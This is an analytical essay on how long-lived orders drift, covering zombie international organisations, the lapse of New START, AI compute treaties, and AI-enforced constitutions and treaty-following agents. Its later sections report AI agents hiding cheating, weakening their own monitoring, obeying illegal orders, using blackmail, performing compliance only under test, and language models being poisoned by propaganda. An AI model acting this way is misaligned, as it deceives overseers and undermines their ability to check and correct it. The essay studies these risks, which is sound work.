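Drift can also provoke a correction. Galvin and Hacker followed four American policies as they drifted. The original supporters of each policy had to adapt, and new groups formed to represent people whom the old rules served badly. This pressure eventually contributed to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose the cases for variety, so the even split does not show how often drifting policies get fixed. Groups that could not change a policy usually turned to another authority that their opponents did not control. People in a singleton could do the same at lower levels of government, but they would have no equal alternative to the highest authority.

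### Organisations that only meet

International organisations can decline a long way without ending. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 that were meant to promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. For each year, Gray put each organisation in one of three categories:

| Category | Test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | It met at least once, and its members traded with one another at least as much as expected | about 52% |
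| Zombie | It still operated, but its members traded less than expected | nearly 38% |
| Dead | The standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive | about 10% |

A model estimated the expected trade from the size of the countries' economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a language, a border or a colonial past. Among organisations that were not dead, about four in ten were zombies.

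The Arab Maghreb Union, which several North African governments founded in the late 1980s, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012, but nobody dissolved it. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, but such a count misses cases like this one.

Trade is a crude test of whether an organisation works, because members may trade a lot for reasons unrelated to the organisation, and it may succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little free trade, but it took up security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but many organisations almost certainly survive without doing what their founders wanted.

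Gray found that organisations were more likely to be fully functioning if their staff could act independently and their offices were in cities where talented people wanted to work. Location would matter less in a singleton, which would not have to compete with similar organisations for good officials. Staff independence could matter just as much, because powerful members might still refuse to let officials enforce the rules against them.

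A zombie organisation can also recover. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve its legal authority and expertise until governments want to use them again. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation lost its main purpose in the 1950s, when the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, ended. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which does quite different work from the original organisation.

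### New START

Inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped almost six years before the treaty expired. The treaty capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option to add five.

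| Period | Inspections | Exchanges of data | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2020 | yes | yes | in force |
| 2020 to February 2023 | no | yes | in force |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | no | suspended | in force, but hard to verify |
| Since 5 February 2026 | no | no | none |

The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. They extended the treaty on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). On 28 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges. Russia did not withdraw from the treaty (The Moscow Times, 2026), and it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The US State Department told Congress that it could no longer confirm that Russia was doing so. One critic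 said the United States should not have kept to the limits without demanding that inspections resume (RFE/RL).

The pandemic was a good reason to suspend inspections temporarily. By the time it eased, relations were so bad that inspections could not restart without an agreement, which the two sides could not reach, so the suspension continued by default.

Russia proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired. On 7 February, two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее»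 стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the limits had lapsed and that the two governments were not talking about them.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Associated Press described the results as modest in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. More talks are planned, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

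The order in which the parties to New START abandoned its provisions is more relevant to a singleton than the reasons the treaty ended, since a singleton would have no rival superpower and its founders would probably not give its constitution an expiry date. The parties gave up inspections first, then information sharing, and finally the limits, so for its last three years the treaty was in force mostly on paper.

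### A treaty designed to be updated

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty meant to prevent both kinds of drift. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it was safe to do so. The treaty would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

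A fixed limit of this kind would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train better systems with the same amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year. After ten years, a training run just under the limit could produce a system that would have needed about 1,000 times the limit at the start. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets the parties change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect. Few governments would have a say in such changes, because the executive council would start with only the United States and China.

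Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the AI chips, whereas New START's inspectors made occasional visits. This should make a lapse harder to overlook, since someone would have to send the inspectors away, not just fail to schedule the next visit. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the need for inspections.

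The small council protects well against gridlock but does little to stop its own members from weakening the limits. If both governments wanted more powerful AI, they could raise the thresholds. They could also leave them unchanged while training methods improved, which would attract less attention. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

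### What a ruler doesn't hear

A ruler who learns that a law is out of date can change it the same day, and nobody can veto the change. People who gain from the outdated law therefore have to keep the ruler from finding out.

In 1729, when China was importing about 200 chests of opium a year, the Yongzheng Emperor banned its sale for smoking. Later emperors repeated and widened the ban. But officials on the coast took bribes to let the drug in and had no reason to tell Beijing. By the late 1830s imports had reached nearly 40,000 chests a year. In 1839 the Daoguang Emperor sent an official, Lin Zexu, to Guangzhou with special powers, and within months Lin had destroyed more than 20,000 chests. Britain responded with a war, which a singleton would not have to fear. The ban had been failing for a century, but once the emperor focused on it, enforcement revived faster than most legislatures could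 have managed.

No ruler can pay that much attention to everything. A ruler who works 3,000 hours a year and gives each subject two hours can examine 1,500 subjects a year. If governing the world involves 150,000 subjects, the ruler can examine each one only once a century.

For the rest, a ruler relies on reports, and honest ones can be dangerous to write. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialise China, officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages based on such claims, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him, which probably discouraged others from speaking up.

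Even mild reluctance to report bad news adds up over several levels of government. If officials at each of five levels pass on 80% of the bad news they receive, only about a third of it reaches the top. Bad news can also reach the top through courts, newspapers and opposition parties. A ruler could tolerate all of these, but he would have to put up with public criticism from people he could easily silence.

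An AI ruler could run many copies of itself to read far more reports, so limited attention would be less of a problem. It would still depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the reports. AI agents might be no more honest than Mao's officials, since most of the models that Britain's AI Security Institute caught cheating did not admit it.

### Whether machine enforcers would relax

AI agents need not get bored, take bribes or feel sorry for people, as human inspectors do, but they can stop checking for other reasons. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents could act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference arose because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator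 publish a safety specification. The first remedy relies on an agent's judgement and the second on a written text, so at this small scale enforcement could be made to work under either a ruler or rules. A world government would divide its enforcement among millions of agents, and it would have to assign each check to a particular agent.

Machine enforcers might also put an immediate order ahead of the law. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated businesses where obeying an order would break European Union law. In one test, an executive told an agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. When nobody mentioned the law, the agents complied with it in 31% of runs on average. When the testers told them to follow EU law, gave them the relevant text and described the breaches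 to avoid, average compliance rose only to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

A reader objected that the title was misleading because the agents did not break the law on their own initiative. Someone had ordered them to do something illegal while also telling them to obey the law. Another reader replied that this was realistic, since a company's lawyers might write one instruction and its marketing department the other. The same thing could easily happen in a world government, where the constitution would stay in the machines' instructions while a local official told them to do something else.

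These tests capture how agents behaved at one time, so they do not measure drift over years. The problem also looks at least partly fixable. When the foundation checked how often models did things their own developers' usage policies forbid, the rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. AI judges produced those figures, and many of the policies are vague, but a gap that large probably reflects real differences in training.

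An enforcer can also weaken the system that checks on it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

Even if developers solved all of this and built enforcers that never relaxed, the rules could still go out of date, and people sometimes cope with an outdated rule by not enforcing it. An English statute of 1713 made it a capital crime to steal goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house. Parliament left the figure unchanged for over a century while prices rose, and juries often saved thieves from hanging by valuing the goods at 39 shillings. If machines had valued the goods correctly, more thieves would have been hanged. The extra hangings might have forced Parliament to change the law sooner, or they might have turned people against the government.

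### Decay without competitors

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a world government would tend to decay because it would have no competitors. Complex systems become harder to change as people adapt them piece by piece. Programmers who keep patching an old program find that each patch breaks something else, until it is easier to write a new one. Firms and governments likewise accumulate procedures and people who depend on those procedures. People have coped because new programs, firms and states replace the old ones. Nothing could replace a world government in this way, so it might keep decaying until it collapsed.

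Hanson makes a similar argument about culture. Customs change constantly, partly at random, and societies that adopted harmful ones used to lose out to other societies. If the whole world shared one culture, harmful changes could build up without that check.

The argument makes a stronger case that a singleton would decay than that it would collapse. Japan's shoguns cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s, and over the next two centuries their armies fell far behind Europe's. They still held power until 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand that the country open its ports. A singleton would have no outside powers to challenge it, so it might last even longer while becoming steadily less competent.

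One reply to Hanson is that a world government could reset its enforcement software, just as it could reset an AI whose aims had drifted. It could run the original and current versions on the same test cases every year, and restore the original if the current version did worse. This would deal with enforcers that had become lax, and would be much easier than replacing a whole civil service.

Restoring software from a backup would not help with changes in the world, because the restored software would be no more current than on the day it was stored. It would not change the population either. Employers who had built their health plans around the 1974 clause would have fought to keep it no matter how often someone reset the regulators. Much of the decay that Hanson describes is in laws and the interests that grow up around them, which a government cannot restore from a backup.

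The tests could lapse as well. Somebody has to pay for them and act on the results, and after 300 years without a failure they would be as easy to cut as the factory inspectors. A government could automate the tests so that nobody could skip them, but it would still need people to write new ones, because tests written at its founding would not cover anything invented since.

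## Constitutions and treaties enforced by AI

A world government might try to combine the two forms by writing a constitution and building an AI whose only aim is to enforce it. The text would fix the order's aims, and the AI would supply the judgement in new cases that Plato thought written law lacked. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this in four steps:

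1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police machines could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building machines that don't, and defer to the AGI when the constitution is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it thinks, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
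4. Reload the original AGI to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still have their original goal.

MacAskill concludes that a constitution enforced by AI "could operate indefinitely". He allows for it to be very complex, so it could presumably include elections, courts and an amendment procedure.

### Asking the founders

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. A shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. Unlike Hoadly's absent lawgiver, a stored founder could keep correcting interpreters forever.

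But Madison and Hamilton disagreed about the Constitution within three years of its ratification. In 1791 Hamilton wanted Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to do so. President Washington sided with Hamilton. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank because the country had long accepted that Congress had this power. The ghosts' answer would therefore depend on which founder was asked and what year his ghost came from.

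If technology allowed it, an order could store its founders as software copies of their brains. If not, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could store an AI that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. The AI could also keep a huge amount of data about the founders and use it to predict their views on cases they never discussed. Writing preserves far less of what people think. For example, nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create, because they did not record enough of their views.

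These discussions might be most useful before the AI took power, when the founders could still settle any disagreements they exposed. The AI would have to guess the founders' views on questions that nobody had raised. An AI trained on Madison's opinions as of 1791 would probably have predicted that he would never sign a national bank charter, but he signed one in 1816.

### A weapon nobody imagined

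Suppose a world constitution bans any weapon that can kill or injure large numbers of people. Three hundred years later, nearly everyone has a brain implant of a kind the founders had never heard of, and a provincial police force invents a transmitter that can make everyone in a city fall asleep for six hours. The police want to use it to end riots. The signal itself injures nobody, but anyone who controlled the transmitter could put a city's defenders to sleep and walk in.

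An AI inspector finds the transmitter and must decide whether it raises a constitutional question. If the inspector compares it with a list of known weapons and finds no match, the case ends without reaching the stored interpreter.

If the inspector has doubts, its next step depends on who interprets the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare two arrangements. In one, each enforcement AI has its own understanding of the constitution, and supervisors check that this understanding has not changed too much. In the other, one central source interprets the constitution, and every other AI tries to follow that interpretation.

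They favour the central source if the constitution is complex and distances are short enough for quick communication. The order could then devote a great deal of resources to getting one interpretation right. Supervisors would only have to check that an AI could predict the centre's answers fairly well and was trying to follow them, and an AI that was unsure would ask the centre. Separate interpreters might ban the transmitter in one province and permit it in the next, which could eventually lead to conflict.

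A central interpreter is also a single point of failure. Finnveden and his co-authors would reduce this danger by having several central interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. This would help only if the interpreters were different enough not to make the same mistakes.

In the transmitter case, the order now starts a fresh copy of the original AI, which knows nothing about the past 300 years. Someone has to brief it, and two accurate briefings could lead to opposite rulings. The copy might allow the transmitter if it heard only that riots killed 212 people last year and that the police have a sedation system that caused three minor injuries in trials on 40,000 volunteers. It might ban the transmitter if it heard only that a provincial government can make a whole city unconscious without warning or consent.

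Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that the choice of summary could change the judgement. They would brief several copies of the AI differently, then let the copies discuss the case and advise on how to brief others. That should catch much of the accidental bias, but it would be less effective against someone who controlled the underlying facts. If the provincial police ran the trials and kept the records, every summary would contain the police's injury figures.

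A judge that starts afresh each time also creates an opportunity that no human court offers. Someone with access to a stored copy could rehearse arguments on it in private. Suppose that each accurate summary written in favour of the transmitter has an independent 20% chance of persuading the interpreter. If the police test ten of them on a private copy, their chance of finding at least one that works is

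1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

They can then submit that one, and the official copy will have no record of the failed attempts. Human lawyers also tailor their arguments to a judge, but they can't put the same case to the same judge ten times and erase the judge's memory after each attempt.

The order could let opponents of the transmitter brief the stored copies too, and require several independent officials to unlock one. These precautions would work best against outsiders, because the officials and AIs that run the system would need access to do their jobs and would often have a stake in the result.

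Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that if the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could pick an option that was not ideal but definitely not catastrophic. Here, it would probably ban the transmitter. They also point out that an AI enforcing a weapons ban would not have to decide every borderline case as its creators would have, provided it stopped all the egregious uses and rarely interfered with normal life. By that standard, one wrong decision about a police device would hardly matter unless the police could use the device to seize power, and the interpreter would have to judge that risk from the same summaries.

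### Treaties that enforce themselves

Rival countries could use similar technology to bind each other. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that two countries could agree to restrict their automated militaries so that neither could break a treaty, and could verify each other's restrictions. Or a third party could run "treaty bots" that enforce the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

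The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving six months' notice and leaving, as the treaty allowed. A country could not leave a treaty that its own army enforced against it. If every major power joined such a treaty, the result could be a singleton without a conquest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that even countries with serious disagreements might accept this, because they could build an AI to uphold a compromise and give it the military power to do so. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future leaders to keep the compromise.

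Without a treaty, several countries might each lock in a different constitution. A reader of MacAskill's shorter article asked whether natural selection among these permanent institutions would shape the future more than their founders' values. A self-enforcing treaty might prevent that competition, but only if each country could trust the others' AI systems.

MacAskill writes that the two sides would need to verify that all police and military AIs and robots in both countries were aligned with the treaty. He expects this to become possible, at least in principle, as researchers learn what an AI's weights mean. Checking a sample would not be enough. Suppose a country has a million military AIs and its rival may examine 1,000 of them at random. If 10,000 are secretly free to break the treaty, the rival is almost certain to find at least one. If only 20 are, the rival has about a 2% chance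 of finding one. Those 20 could be enough to break the treaty if they were in command.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. To check the agents, each side could confirm that the other's data centres were running model weights both had approved. It could also monitor energy use there for signs of computation missing from an agent's stated reasoning, and compare the agent's legal judgements with those of a certified AI from a third party.

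Inspectors could check the weights on every machine they knew about, which would solve the sampling problem. But these checks would not reveal a secret data centre, or agents that a private company ran on a government's behalf, though Maas and Olasunkanmi think a large data centre would be hard to hide. Each upgrade to the agents would also require new approval, so the countries would have to keep cooperating even though the treaty was supposed to enforce itself.

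### Choosing a method of interpretation

In one version of the proposal, a treaty-following agent would reason in writing before acting. It would look for treaty provisions the action might breach, consider plausible readings of them, and consult other sources of law if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. Its designers would have built the treaty into the way it chose actions, so it would not need to respect the law or fear punishment to comply.

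But they would also have to choose how the agent interpreted the treaty. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, published by Lawfare, raises the same question about AI that follows domestic law, and treats the choice between a law's wording and its purpose as a design decision. In the transmitter case, the ban's wording probably allows the device, but the purpose of the ban probably forbids it.

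Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two solutions. In the first, agents could use the ordinary rules of international law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These require an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also take into account how the parties have applied the treaty since they made it.

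That last requirement would let a treaty's meaning change through practice, much as the Security Council's practice changed the meaning of an abstention. It would also give governments a reason to plant false evidence of what states had done. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. Such campaigns have mostly had political aims so far, but someone could use the same method to change how AI systems interpret a treaty.

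The other solution is for the parties to write their own rules of interpretation. They could define technical terms in great detail and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents had to follow, and which could decide hypothetical cases in advance. This would keep people in charge of the treaty's meaning, although Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that the tribunal might move so far from what the parties intended that some would withdraw.

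The parties could also specify that only the conduct of treaty-following agents counts as later practice, which would make false evidence harder to plant. However, the agents would then interpret the treaty partly by their own past conduct, so an early mistake they all shared could become the accepted reading.

Neither solution determines how impartial an agent should be. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that suits the government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would use agents that took no account of their interests. Two countries' agents might therefore each comply with a treaty as they understood it and still behave quite differently. Reagan had a legal opinion supporting the broad reading of the missile treaty, and an American agent that accepted any defensible reading might have gone ahead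 with the tests.

Lack of legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students in 2025, the entries received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. Knowing how an AI reached its conclusion is harder. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questions revealed that they had instead searched the general literature and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

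Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that governments might accept this if they could test the agents until the answers satisfied them. That seems reasonable for a treaty meant to last 20 years. Over thousands of years, most difficult cases would be ones nobody had tested, and two methods that gave the same answers in every test could give different answers in those cases.

### Whether obedience would last

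Even a perfect method of interpretation would not help if the AI stopped following it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI obey the law reliably and permanently. She cites experiments in which AI models recognised tests and changed their behaviour to pass them, and others in which agents used blackmail despite explicit instructions not to. She worries about "performative compliance", in which an AI obeys the law only while people are checking.

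Supporters of law-following AI say that law is a better target than moral values because it is more precise, has recognised sources and provides ways to settle disputes. Hernandez Delgado replies that this doesn't solve the technical problem of getting an AI to adopt any standard at all. She also doubts that law would remain so precise in practice. An AI that followed only the letter of the law would look for the nearest harmful action that the wording allowed. To follow the spirit of the law, it would have to understand what the law was for, which requires much of the moral and social judgement that supporters hoped to avoid.

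The second argument seems to go too far. An AI could learn the purpose of a weapons ban from its drafting history, as judges regularly do with laws, without settling what is right in general. But the first is a serious objection, and neither Maas and Olasunkanmi nor the supporters of law-following AI claim to have solved the problem. The supporters acknowledge that developers can't yet reliably make an AI do even what its user intends.

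A singleton would have some advantages over today's developers in aligning AI. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that locking in a set of values requires only AI of roughly human ability, which should be easier to align than something much more intelligent. A dominant government could also ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of an AI's network. These advantages would help most if the government had them before it handed power to the AI. But competition may be fiercest before the handover, because whoever finishes first might control the world.

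An AI that only pretended to comply would be especially dangerous in MacAskill's scheme, because he would check all later systems against the original AGI. If the original was disloyal, it would approve disloyal successors and reject honest ones, and every backup would be disloyal too.

### How developers combine rules and judgement

AI companies already write documents setting out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes two broad approaches, which are to give a model clear rules and procedures or to try to give it good values and judgement. Anthropic mostly chose the second, comparing it to the way people trust experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of following a checklist. It hopes that Claude will then act well in situations that no rule anticipated.

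Claude's constitution keeps a few firm rules, which it calls hard constraints. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that one of them forbids help with biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to create examples and to rank Claude's answers. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page document is addressed mainly to Claude. It gives reasons even for the firm rules, because Anthropic wants Claude to understand the rules and ideally agree with them.

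OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company called its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In 2025 the document combined rules that users could not override with defaults they could change.

Anthropic therefore uses firm rules for a small number of dangers and leaves most other questions to judgement. A world constitution could do the same, but a firm rule against mass-casualty weapons would not clearly cover the sleep transmitter, so the AI would have to use its own judgement about a device that could overthrow the order.

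Giving reasons could help in such a case. An AI that knew the ban was partly meant to stop any group from overpowering everyone else would have grounds to apply it to the transmitter. But an AI could also use the reasons for a rule against it. If the founders explained that they banned certain weapons because no defence existed, a later AI might conclude that the ban had lapsed once someone invented a defence. Whether that would be drift or good interpretation depends on whether the founders cared more about the ban or the reason.

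Each company can rewrite its own document, so neither document is a permanent constitution. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that anyone who controlled the highest level of rules in an earlier version of OpenAI's document could direct the whole system towards any objective. A world order built this way would have the same weakness as long as someone could edit those rules.

### A rule-based order or an agent with a text

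There is a good case that an AI-enforced constitution would be a rule-based order. The AI's only aim would be to enforce the text, and it could not lawfully replace the text with something it preferred. If shown that it had misread a clause, it would have reason to correct the mistake, whereas a dictator who had misread his own decree could issue another. Citizens could also read the constitution and recognise a bad ruling, just as Hart's players could see that the scorer was wrong.

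If the views of MacAskill's ghosts are decisive, however, citizens who recognise a bad ruling can do nothing about it. Hoadly thought that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law is the true lawgiver. The stored AI would have that authority, so its interpretation would prevail even over the plain meaning of the text. It would also control the police and the army.

The four steps alone seem to create an agent-based order if the test is whether the text or the person in charge prevails in a conflict. The ruler would be an AI that sincerely believes it is following a text. The order could become rule-based if some other body could overrule the AI and the AI would accept the result. For example, the constitution might let two thirds of voters reverse any ruling. If they voted to ban the transmitter after the AI had allowed it, the AI would have to enforce the ban.

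The AI would still have to decide whether the vote was valid. It might find that the province had intimidated voters, as a law-following machine perhaps should have found if it had judged the German election of March 1933. Whoever announces the results can capture a machine that accepts every announced result, but a machine that may reject results has some of a ruler's discretion. An independent court could share that decision, but it would be another institution that someone could capture.

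### What the founders would have to get right

If it worked, an AI-enforced constitution would remove several dangers that have ended earlier orders. The interpreter would not die, so no succession could change the order's aims. A president who declared the constitution void, as Vargas did, would have no soldiers to help him. Judges could not gradually change the text's meaning over generations, because the order could consult the original interpreter every time.

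Enforcement would also be less likely to lapse, although that could cause problems. The Lawfare report says that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that legislators may never have intended some rules to apply in every case. Founders would therefore have to decide how strict the machines should be, which human officials usually work out as they go.

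The constitution would still have gaps and become outdated, and the interpreter would still depend on others' accounts of the world. An attacker who could forge the signature on the stored AI could substitute a different AI.

Mistakes made at the start would matter most. Founders could word a rule badly, choose the wrong method of interpretation, or fail to notice that the AI was loyal to one of its developers. Later generations in an ordinary state might discover and correct such a mistake, but here the backups and resets would preserve it.

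A simple model shows how this changes the risk. Let q be the chance that the founders make a serious mistake that nobody can later correct, and let h be the yearly chance that the order fails in some other way. The chance that it still serves its intended purpose after t years is

(1 − q) × exp(−ht)

Suppose q is 20% and h is 1 in 10 million. The order then has a 72% chance of serving its purpose for a million years. Making it ten times safer after the founding would raise that to 79%, while halving the chance of a founding mistake would raise it to 81%.

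Founders could look for mistakes by running the system for 50 years while human courts could still overrule it. That would expose problems in ordinary cases, but not one that first appears with a new weapon in year 300. Founders could instead give people a permanent power to correct the AI. Fewer founding mistakes would then last, but someone might capture that power. The table compares the locked order above with a correctable one that has a 5% chance of a lasting founding mistake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year.

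| Order | Serves its purpose after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Correctable | 86% | 35% | effectively none |

With these invented figures, the correctable order is the better choice for about the first 1,700 years. Founders who wanted their constitution to last a million years would have to give up the power to correct it and accept a one in five chance of making a serious mistake permanent.
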